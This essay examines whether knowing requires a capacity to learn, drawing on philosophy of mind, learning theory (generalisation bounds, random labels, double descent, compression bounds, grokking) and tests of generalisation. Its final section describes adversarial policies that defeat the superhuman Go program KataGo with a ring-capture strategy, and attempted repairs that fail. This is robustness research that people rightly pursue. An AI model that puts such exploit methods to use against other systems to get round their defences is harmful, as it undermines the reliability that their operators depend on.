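Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is about thought, not action. Someone who can think that Ana is hungry, and who has the concept of being tall, must also be able to think that Ana is tall. If they can think about Ben, they must also be able to think that Ben is hungry. With concepts of ten people and ten properties, they can form a hundred such thoughts, and an eleventh property immediately gives them ten more. A system with an unconnected state for each combination would need ten new states to do the same, and on Evans's view none of its states would be thoughts about Ana or Ben.

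If knowing a fact involves being able to think it, the constraint excludes systems that have only isolated responses. FaceNet can place a photograph of Ana near other photographs of her, but it cannot represent that she is hungry. The constraint applies less clearly to know-how, since a good move in Go need not express a thought made up of concepts.

The constraint does not support premise 2, even though recombination produces something new. A mind with a fixed stock of concepts could form every possible combination of them without acquiring another, so the constraint does not require a capacity to learn. It may also be too strict for animals. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on which she asked for. This is some evidence that he had separate concepts, but it falls far short of unrestricted combination. In *Understanding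 Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a milder condition, on which beliefs combine with other beliefs and with different motives "to varying degrees". An animal might meet this condition if it used what it knows about a pond both when thirsty and when hot.

### Innate knowledge and copies

A young garden spider builds a good web at its first attempt, without having seen one. Many people would say it knows how to build a web, and Piccinini and Hetherington's account also leaves room for innate knowledge, but Dretske's does not. He compares such cases with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Evolution gave the plant an internal state that tracks the season, but the change of colour is not an action.

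The spider example does not directly refute premise 2, because the spider may be able to learn other things, but it does cast doubt on the weaker claim that an agent must have learned whatever it knows. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement of learning mainly for the sake of argument, and his own proposal ties having a goal to a history of "learning or selection", which could include evolution. Anyone who still requires learning must say that the spider builds its web without knowing how. That view is possible, but the comparison with a plant is not enough to support it, since a spider adapts its web to the twigs available.

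Copies raise a different problem. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have its abilities at once, without ever having practised. Engineers routinely duplicate networks, though nobody can duplicate a person. If an agent must itself have learned what it knows, then AlphaGo Zero knows how to play Go but a copy on another computer does not, even though the two would play equally well. It seems better to trace the copy's competence back to the original's training. The weaker premise then requires that the competence come from learning, either by this system or by another that passed on the result.

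### Amnesia and frozen weights

In 1953, surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form hardly any lasting memories of new facts or events. But he kept much of what he had learned before, including his vocabulary, and he clearly still knew what words meant. Knowledge therefore does not require the ability to store new facts permanently.

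Molaison is not a clean counterexample to premise 2, though, because he could still learn in other ways. He got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. He could also keep new information in mind for a while if nothing distracted him. For a cleaner counterexample, suppose Ana takes a drug that leaves her able to use everything she has learned but unable to learn anything new. When someone asks her for the capital of France, she still says "Paris", for the same reasons as before. It would be very strange to say that the drug made her stop knowing this, even if its effect were permanent.

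A defender of premise 2 may reply that Ana still belongs to a kind that can normally learn, just as a dog that has lost a leg still belongs to a four-legged species. But this changes the premise, which no longer requires Ana herself to have the capacity. The revised premise also makes it hard to exclude frozen networks, since they belong to a kind whose members can learn. Engineers can also restart their training, whereas nobody could restore Molaison's memory.

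An argument from the philosopher Grace Helton appears to exclude frozen networks more directly. She argues that you have a belief only if you ought to change it in response to strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. So a state that a system cannot revise in response to such evidence is not a belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) considers this as a possible objection to the claim that language models have beliefs, since their weights do not change in use. If knowledge requires belief, it is also an objection to the claim that they have knowledge.

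Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models learn "in context", from the text in front of them. A model that has just read the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi will often do better when the user asks for Marie Curie's. It loses what it learned this way when the session ends, but people forget things too. They also allow that only the model's active states may count as beliefs, because the states stored in its weights never change. This is a drawback of their reply, because people who say that a model knows the capital of France usually mean something stored, which the model has even when nobody is asking about France.

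Molaison's case suggests a better reply. Someone could have persuaded him that one of his old beliefs was false, but he would have held it again once he had forgotten the conversation. If he had the belief before and after, as it is natural to say, then temporary revision must be enough to satisfy Helton's requirement. A language model's stored states can then satisfy it too, if evidence in the prompt can override them. FaceNet has no comparable way to revise an output. AlphaGo Zero is an intermediate case, because its search can replace the move that its network ranks first, but the network will rank the same move first the next time.

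### Narrow experts and whether AlphaGo plays Go

A Go master who knows about nothing else is not a counterexample to premise 2, because she could still learn to cook. The difficult cases are animals and machines that can learn only a few kinds of thing, and the digger wasp is again an example. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* describes wasps that keep track of up to nine burrows among hundreds that look nearly identical. They remember when they last visited each burrow and how much food they left there, and deliver food with an error rate of 1.5%. They probably can't use this memory for much else, but it is still natural to say that such a wasp knows which of her burrows needs food.

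Lyre doubts that some narrow programs even do what people say they do. He denies that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, really plays chess. It used brute computing power to search a huge tree of moves, relied on rules of thumb from human experts and could not learn. Lyre compares it to an imaginary machine described by Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. He thinks the comparison fits AlphaGo much less well because AlphaGo learned for itself. AlphaGo's pieces also have meaning within the game, since that meaning is entirely the role they play in it.

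However, learning does not seem to separate the two programs from Block's machine. Deep Blue calculated its evaluations of positions that nobody had listed, so it was not a table. AlphaGo would have played exactly as it did if programmers had typed in its weights by hand. Any real table has gaps that new cases reveal, but Block's imaginary table is complete, so we would have to look inside the machine to see what is wrong. These cases fit the weaker premise that a knower must generalise within its field by some means other than looking up stored answers.

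Lyre raises another doubt about AlphaGo, based on a thought experiment of Wittgenstein's. A god creates a replica of part of England that exists for two minutes, and in it a man does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. According to Lyre, Wittgenstein thinks the man does not calculate, because he is not part of any practice of mathematics. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it takes no part in the shared practice of the game. This argument requires a community, not a capacity to learn. A frozen program that played at a Go club every week might come closer to meeting that requirement than one that kept learning alone in a data centre.

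### Facts that have to be memorised

Some knowledge does not seem to involve generalisation even within a field. A person has to memorise that Paris is the capital of France, because no rule derives it from the capitals of other countries. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, use this as an example of beneficial memorisation. They say that recognising a new kind of vase requires generalisation, while answering factual questions requires memory of the training examples. If knowing that Paris is the capital of France is just memorising a fact, then not all knowledge involves generalisation.

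This is right about how people acquire the fact, but knowing it takes more than storing it. A tourist who has memorised a French sentence about Paris without understanding it can repeat the sentence, but does not know the fact it states. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital can infer that a friend in Lyon is not in the capital, even if she has never considered this before. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish generalisation as a process, which forms a rule or concept from examples, from generalisation as an "operator", which applies the result to new data. Memorising a fact does not require the process, but knowing it involves something like the operator, because the knower has to apply the fact in new situations.

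The reply should not require too many inferences. A child may know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing what a parliament is, so she cannot infer that the French parliament probably sits there. Requiring every inference would bring back the extreme definition in Fierro and colleagues' survey, which no human could satisfy. It is more reasonable to require some inferences that draw on other things the knower already knows. This is a modest kind of generalisation, and Ana could still do it after taking the pill.

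Ilievski and colleagues also cite the claim that Biden is the president of the United States as an example of harmful memorisation. The claim was true when many models stored it but is now false. A frozen model can lose this knowledge and keep its knowledge about Paris.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the challenge that memorisation poses to the view that language models represent the world. The sceptic claims that these models store huge numbers of answers and extend them to new questions by shallow shortcuts, so there is no need to suppose that they reason. Goldstein and Levinstein first reply that the strength of this challenge depends on what representation requires. Memorised answers qualify if it requires only states that carry information, but memorisation may rule it out if it requires robust models of a subject or recognisable reasoning. They then argue that language models do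 more than memorise.

One of their examples is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A twelve-hour clock has 144 such sums. A network that had memorised 100 of them would have to guess the other 44, while one that had found the rule would get them all right. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on sums like these. At first it answered all its training examples correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data it could do the new sums too, and it then lost the parts that had stored individual answers. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The network did equally well on the omitted games.

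These experiments refute the claim that networks can only memorise. They do less to answer the objection from facts, because a network can discover the rules of modular addition and Othello, but there is no rule for working out a country's capital. A network's success with unseen sums does not show whether a chatbot's answer about Paris is more than a stored string of words. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the chatbot uses the fact in inferences that did not appear in its training data.

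### Agency on several dimensions

In Premise 2, agency is something a system either has or lacks. Dung instead describes it along five dimensions, without trying to combine them into a single score, so one system may have more agency than another in some respects and less in others. Learning matters to only some of these dimensions.

| Dimension | What it involves | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|
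| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations | None at the minimal level, which bacteria reach |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt | A high level requires relying more on learning than on innate knowledge |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | None |
| Planning | Taking steps because of what they make possible later | The system must have learned some of these connections |
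| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Beliefs must adjust to new evidence |

Even a highly autonomous system can have a good deal of innate knowledge. Dung requires only enough learning for a system to develop behaviour and goals that its designer did not give it, and counts cats as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives. Dung's requirement is closer to premise 2 than anything Dretske requires, but cats can learn far fewer kinds of thing than people can.

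Knowledge does not require a high score on every dimension of agency. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy on Dung's account but may know as much as anyone else. Autonomy also seems unnecessary. ChatGPT acts only when prompted, but a person who spoke only when spoken to would not know any less.

Intentionality is more relevant because it involves beliefs. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether this reflection is necessary. If knowledge required such reflection, small children and most animals would know nothing. Without reflection, the proposal requires only a set of beliefs that can combine and that respond to evidence, which is much less than a generalised capacity to learn.

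Lyre also uses several dimensions, but he uses them to describe possible AI systems rather than agency. His three main ones are generalisation, grounding (how a system's states get their meaning) and a group of "self-x" properties that includes self-learning. Deep Blue is low on all three. AlphaGo is much higher on self-learning, and AlphaZero, which mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, is also higher on generalisation. Premise 2 in effect requires a high position on both self-learning and generalisation. Lyre suggests that very general systems may be impossible without some learning or grounding, but even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a knower has to be general.

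Accounts on which agency comes in degrees also make it harder to draw a definite conclusion from premise 2, because the conclusion depends on how much agency is enough for knowledge. Neither Dung nor Lyre proposes a threshold. The problem is smaller for know-how, which also comes in degrees, since one person can know better than another how to swim. It is less clear what it would mean to know only to some degree that Paris is the capital of France.

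### The versions of premise 2 that survive

As stated, premise 2 is too strong. Ana still knows the capital of France after the pill takes away her capacity to learn, and a wasp that can learn only a few kinds of thing knows which burrow needs food. The premise may be true of more demanding kinds of agency, such as that of Ryle's skilled agent, who keeps improving. But none of the arguments shows that every knower must be that kind of agent. Four weaker versions of the premise are more defensible.

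| Version | Capacity it demands | Allows | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competence must come from learning | Past learning of that competence, by this system or one it copies | Ana after the pill, frozen networks and their copies | The spider's innate web-building |
| The system must generalise within its field | Success in new cases or, for a fact, some new inferences | AlphaGo Zero, and FaceNet with faces like those in its training | The tourist's memorised sentence, incomplete look-up tables |
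| Beliefs must respond to evidence | Revision of a belief, at least temporarily | Molaison, and language models that accept corrections | FaceNet |
| Thoughts must recombine | Use of each concept in combination with others | People, and possibly language models | FaceNet |

The requirement to generalise within a field has the best support, because it explains what is wrong with the wasp's supposed routine and the tourist's sentence, and does not exclude people with amnesia. The requirement of past learning is more doubtful, since it implies that the spider does not know how to build a web. The requirements about evidence and recombination concern beliefs and thoughts, so they apply mainly to knowledge-that. Ana would fail the evidence requirement if her pill prevented even temporary revision, and its defenders would then have to say that she no longer believes that Paris is the capital. All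 four are at most necessary conditions, since responding correctly to a new temperature does not give a thermostat knowledge. None of the four requires the ability to acquire new kinds of competence, so frozen weights alone do not prevent a network from meeting them.

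## What learning theory proves about generalisation

According to the best supported of these weaker premises, a knower must generalise within its field. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when good performance on training examples guarantees good performance on new cases. Its theorems apply to anything that uses data to choose a rule, so they require no assumptions about minds. They do depend on other assumptions, which are easy to overlook when someone quotes only the conclusion.

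### True error, training error and the gap

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard definitions for a task of this kind. They assume a fixed source that produces photographs x with correct labels y, each one independently of the others. The true error of a rule h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh case from this source:

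true error = P(h(x) ≠ y)

Nobody can calculate the true error directly, because nobody knows the source exactly. We can calculate the training error, which is the share of the n training examples that h gets wrong. The gap is the true error minus the training error. If a network mislabels 2% of its training photographs and would mislabel 5% of new ones, the gap is 3 percentage points.

A network that generalises well has both a low training error and a small gap. If half the photographs show cats, a program that always answers "cat" has learned nothing, but its gap is close to zero because its training error and true error are both about 50%. A look-up table that stores the training photographs with their labels and answers "cat" to all others has no training error, but a gap of about 50 percentage points.

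### A bound for a finite set of rules

A low training error can be due to luck. Suppose 2²⁰ people, a little over a million, each guess the results of 20 coin tosses. On average, one of them will get all 20 right without any talent for prediction. In the same way, a training procedure that searches through many rules may find one that fits the examples by chance.

For a single rule that someone chose before seeing the examples, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With H candidate rules, the probability that at least one of them has such a gap is at most H times as large. Setting H·e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all the rules at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

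gap ≤ √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The table gives its value for n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Candidate rules | ln H | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.012 |
| 2²⁰ rules | 13.9 | 0.029 |
| All settings of a million 32-bit weights | 22.2 million | 33 |

The last bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but useless, since no error rate can exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

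The first row explains why engineers hold back some data for testing. Once training is over, the network is a single fixed rule. If they test it on 10,000 fresh cases, they can be 95% confident that its true error is at most 1.2 points above its error in the test, however many weights it has. So nobody needs a theory of capacity to find out whether a particular network generalises to cases of the same kind. The theory is supposed to explain why it does, or to predict it before the test. (If the engineers test many networks on the same cases and keep the best one, H is no longer 1 and the test becomes less reliable.)

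Many sets of rules are infinite, so theorists replace ln H with a measure of capacity, which is how flexibly the set can fit arbitrary labels. For two labels, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points that form a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, there is a guarantee that covers every rule in the set and every possible source if and only if the capacity is finite. Capacity differs from the number of adjustable weights. For example, rules based on sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity.

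### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of why a network generalises is that it can learn only a limited set of rules. Either its design restricts the set, or engineers restrict it through regularisation, meaning techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, that give up some fit for a simpler rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same networks in the same way as with the correct labels. Training still succeeded and took only a little longer, although the random labels had nothing to do with the pictures. The table shows the results for one network with about 1.6 million weights, trained without regularisation.

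| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% | 14 points |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% | 90 points |

A bound based on capacity depends on the set of rules and the number of examples, but not on the labels. It therefore has to allow for the 90-point gap with random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true ones. Restricting the bound to the rules that training can reach doesn't solve this, because they include one that fits random labels. Regularisation doesn't explain the smaller gap either, since a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the pictures raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. A larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels that Zhang and colleagues gave to about a million pictures in 1,000 categories.

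The experiment proves that networks can memorise, but not that they only memorise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned whatever regularity was left and memorised the exceptions. The experiment also does not refute the theorem about capacity, because a network may generalise well from photographs of real objects even if nothing guarantees that it would do so from every possible source of data.

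A network that has fitted random labels can still contain useful information. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) took networks that had fitted partly random labels and built a simple classifier that compares a picture's pattern of activity in one layer with the patterns for each class. In all but one case, the classifier for at least one layer labelled new pictures much more accurately than the network did. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier was at best more than twice as accurate as the network. Training may not have produced this information, because the photographs already contain information about their classes. But the result shows that a network's wrong answers are weak evidence that it has stored only particular examples.

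### Double descent

Statisticians used to expect test error to follow a U-shaped curve as the set of rules grows, because a very small set contains no good rule and a very large one contains rules that fit accidents of the training data. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues found a different pattern, called double descent, in several methods, including neural networks. As the network grows, test error falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

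A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through ten data points in exactly one way, and if the measurements are noisy, the curve may swing wildly between them. With a hundred coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and some are smooth. How well the model generalises then depends on which curve the training procedure selects.

The smallest example is a model with two weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training case has the inputs (1, 1) and the target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this case perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3), but for the new inputs (1, 0) these three pairs predict 1, 2 and 5. If training starts from (0, 0), every correction changes both weights by the same amount, because the two inputs are equal, so training ends at (1, 1). Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues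 point out that the usual training procedure tends towards small weights in this way in linear models generally.

Belkin calls the preference for smooth curves a pure form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a set of rules, and they still apply to a small set made up entirely of complicated rules. They know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of an individual rule to generalisation, and they add that how simple a rule is depends on how we describe it.

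The two-weight model illustrates the second point. Suppose someone records the first input in centimetres instead of metres. The training inputs become (100, 1), and the smallest weights that fit now predict almost exactly 2 for the new case instead of 1, although only the unit has changed. A perfect fit to the training data is not evidence against generalisation, as people once thought it was. But to explain why a network generalises, we also need to explain why the fits that training tends to produce suit the task.

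### Bounds from compression

Another kind of bound depends on the rule that training selected and not on the size of the whole set. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each possible rule h a weight P(h), so that all the weights together add up to at most 1. In the bound, ln(1/P(h)) then takes the place of ln H. Equal weights of 1/H give the earlier formula, as one can see from the general version in Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Usually theorists give more weight to rules with short descriptions. If a code that they fixed in advance describes h in L bits, they can set P(h) = 2^(−L), so that

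gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to methods that select a probability distribution over rules. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that these bounds have the important advantage of allowing any procedure for selecting the rule.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network with a million weights that compresses to 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19. Ten thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 33,000 bits. Any code will almost certainly need at least roughly that many bits to describe a network that reproduces them, and at that length the bound is above 1. Compression can therefore distinguish a network that has found a regularity from one that has stored arbitrary labels, which capacity could not do.

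The first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for neural networks date from 2017. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), a compression method from 2022 gave an error estimate of 40.9% for a network that classifies ImageNet pictures. That is high, but well below the 99.9% error rate of random guessing among 1,000 categories.

Researchers first computed bounds for language models by counting each whole document as one example. This gave them so few examples that, to get useful bounds, they had to compress the models until the models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues instead counted tokens (words or pieces of words) and obtained useful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. They also found that as they compressed a model further, it lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise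 structured patterns. We should expect this if a rule takes up little space while every unrelated fact needs its own space.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives typical numbers for such a bound. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The paper's example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens for each weight, and 3 bits per weight after compression. The loss on the training text is about 2 nats (a probability of about 14% for the correct token) and the bound on the gap is about 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8 nats (about 2%). Random guessing would give about 11 nats (0.002%). The guarantee is much better than guessing but very loose, since the gaps that researchers observe in such models tend to be extremely small.

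Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) give the tightest of these bounds in *Requential Coding*. They train a "student" network on text it generates itself. At each step the student generates many samples, and a "teacher" network trained on real text selects one for the student to train on. The finished student can be reconstructed from just its starting point and a record of the selections. This record takes few bits when the two networks make similar predictions, and comes to about one bit per weight for models with the usual ratio of data to weights. In the example from Finzi and colleagues, this would reduce the bound on the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats, if we also leave out their allowance for rounding the weights.

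Qiu and colleagues find that larger models need fewer bits per weight, so the bound gets tighter as models grow. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the record grew faster than the training loss fell. This fits the common experience that too much repetition leads to memorisation. An important limitation is that the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher, which is the model trained in the ordinary way.

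Researchers have also started to apply compression to the later stage of training that rewards verified answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* takes the earlier model as given and compresses only the changes to its weights. Such a bound covers performance on the rewarded task but does not show that the earlier training generalised.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with compression as an explanation, because these bounds are tight only when some short description fits the data, and whether one exists depends on the task. This is a good objection to the claim that the mathematics alone explains generalisation, but it does not weaken the guarantee for a particular network. Once researchers have compressed the network and calculated the bound, it holds with the stated probability, even if no one can explain why the data had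 so much structure.

### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 70 = 17. They trained it on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network at first only stored answers and learned the rule much later, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking".

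When Nanda and colleagues examined the network, they found that it worked with angles. Imagine a clock with 113 hours, on which the number a corresponds to a turn of 2πa/113. A turn for a followed by a turn for b ends at the position for a + b, and full circles drop out automatically, just as multiples of 113 do. The network combines the two turns by means of identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

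The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is a whole number. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others. With k = 1, the two neighbouring answers score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network adds the scores for several values of k, because a wrong answer that comes close for one value scores low for another.

The bound for a finite set is much tighter when the learner can choose only among simple rules. Suppose the training set has 4,000 random pairs. There are 113^12,769 ways to fill in a complete table of answers, and the bound for this set is about 2.7, which is vacuous. There are only 12,769 rules of the form pa + qb modulo 113, and the bound for them is 0.04. A learner restricted to these rules would therefore have a guarantee from the start. The network had no such restriction, so the theorem does not explain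 why it learned the rule. A likely reason is that its training penalised large weights, and a network can represent a compact rule with smaller weights than thousands of separate answers.

The training error could not show any of this, because it was already close to zero when the network had only memorised its answers. The test error showed it late, since parts of the rule were forming inside the network while its answers to new pairs were still poor.

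### Rules and facts in one network

No rule could replace a list of capital cities, so a language model has to retain such facts while it learns the rules of grammar. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical version of this problem. One of its illustrations is English verbs, where a speaker can form "jumped" by a rule but has to memorise "went".

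In the model, each training case is a long list of random numbers x with the label +1 or −1. For most cases, a hidden rule sets the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The remaining share ε are "facts", whose labels are random. The learner is not told which cases are facts. It has to reproduce the random labels, which earlier theorists would have treated as noise that a good learner should ignore. Farné and colleagues measure two errors: the share of facts that the learner recalls wrongly and the share of new cases in which it misapplies the rule.

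Farné and colleagues calculate the results for ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training cases for each number in the list. With so little data, even the best possible method would misapply the rule in 20.1% of new cases. A linear model, which has one weight for each number, can come close to this but cannot also recall the facts well. If it found the hidden rule exactly, it would get about half the facts wrong, because their labels are unrelated to the rule. A far larger model, equivalent to an extremely wide network that trains only its last layer, can recall the facts almost perfectly and still apply the rule well. Size alone is not enough, though, because a second model of the same unlimited width but with a different response function in its units did not do both.

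The larger model succeeds because it can store a fact without disturbing its other answers. It compares each new case with the training cases by means of a similarity ρ, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A simple version of the comparison is

K(ρ) = Aρ + Bρ²

The first term encodes the rule, and the second matters mainly when an input repeats a training case. If each case is a list of 10,000 numbers, two random cases typically have a similarity ρ of about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. A stored exception therefore has its full effect on its own case and about one ten-thousandth of that effect on another.

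This result removes a common reason for thinking that a network must choose between memorising and generalising. In experiments with photographs, Farné and colleagues also found that deeper networks, which learn their own features, handle the conflict better than models that compare inputs in a fixed way. But a "fact" in this model is only a label that the learner returns when it sees exactly the same input again. The model does not cover recognising the fact in other words or drawing conclusions from it, the abilities that separated a person who knows the capital of France from the tourist with the memorised sentence.

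### The no-free-lunch theorem

A sceptic might object that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a general capacity to learn. In the version that Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, for every learning method there is some source of data from which it will probably learn a rule with a high error. Addition modulo 113 shows why. Suppose a learner has seen 4,000 entries in the table of sums, and every way of filling in the rest is equally likely. Then any answer to a new sum has a 1/113 probability of being correct, whatever method the learner used. The 4,000 entries help only if some ways of completing the table are more likely than others.

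The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. The theorem gives predicting a table of arbitrary numbers the same weight as real addition, although people hardly ever face tasks like the former. It also applies to people, who would predict arbitrary entries no better than a network would. A generalised capacity to learn can cover many tasks without covering every logically possible one, so the theorem does not rule it out for people or networks.

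The theorem still allows general guarantees. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that one can prove a method will find nearly the best rule in any set of limited capacity, whatever the source of the data. But such a proof cannot show that the set contains a good rule. That depends on the task, and sometimes on what people already know about it.

### Test cases from the same source

All the guarantees above depend on some link between the training data and later cases. The usual assumption is that both come from the same source and that each case is independent of the others. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

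Recent work on language models relaxes the independence assumption, which is false of text because each word depends on the words before it. Lotfi and colleagues keep the contexts from the training text fixed and ask how well the model would predict if the source supplied a new next token for each of them. If the training text contains "The train was late because of the", the bound covers other ways that sentence might have continued, but not sentences that begin differently. The bounds of 2025 and 2026 from Finzi, Qiu and their colleagues have the same form. These bounds do not require independent examples, but they do not guarantee performance on new documents, and they still assume that the source stays the same.

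If the source changes by a known amount, this limits how much a rule's true error can rise. Let d be the most that the probability of any set of cases differs between the old source and the new one. The cases a rule gets wrong are one such set, so its true error can rise by at most d. Suppose that when engineers trained a network, 1% of the photographs were taken at night, but 31% are now, and nothing else has changed. Then d is 0.3, and a network that had a true error of 2% now has one of at most 32%. This is a worst case, and only tests can show how much accuracy a given network loses.

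If the new cases are entirely unlike the old ones, d is 1 and the limit is vacuous. This happens in Gillies's example of the rule about day and night, where a million more observations from Rome would have been no evidence about the Arctic.

To prove more than this, theorists have to assume something about how the two sources are related, for example that shape distinguishes cats from dogs at night as well as by day. Training data with no night pictures cannot confirm this assumption. The barometer example has the same problem, because a rule learned from past readings may have a small true error only until someone starts to push the needle.

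## What tests show about how far networks generalise and learn

No theorem guarantees that a network will perform well on cases from a new source, so researchers have to test this. Go suits such tests because its rules never change and the best programs are far stronger than any human player.

### Go programs and the ring of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained networks solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a network with search. Each attacking network learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights.

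When KataGo played without search, one attacker won by getting it to pass, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained another attacker against the protected program, and it found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the ban on passing, and the table gives the results for that version. "Visits" are roughly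 the positions KataGo examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, so more search is not a practical cure. (With only 50 games, the figure of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points.)

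The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to most amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others later used the attack against several other strong programs.

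### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against a network trained this way. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. One was to alternate nine rounds of attack and defence. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional layers, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

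| Repair | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

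The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits won only 4% when it used 4,096. The repaired programs also usually beat the attacks they had trained against. But nearly all the new attackers won with another ring, such as a longer one or one with fewer stones inside, and people find these variants about equally easy to defend against. The exception, the attacker that won 91% of games, gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back.

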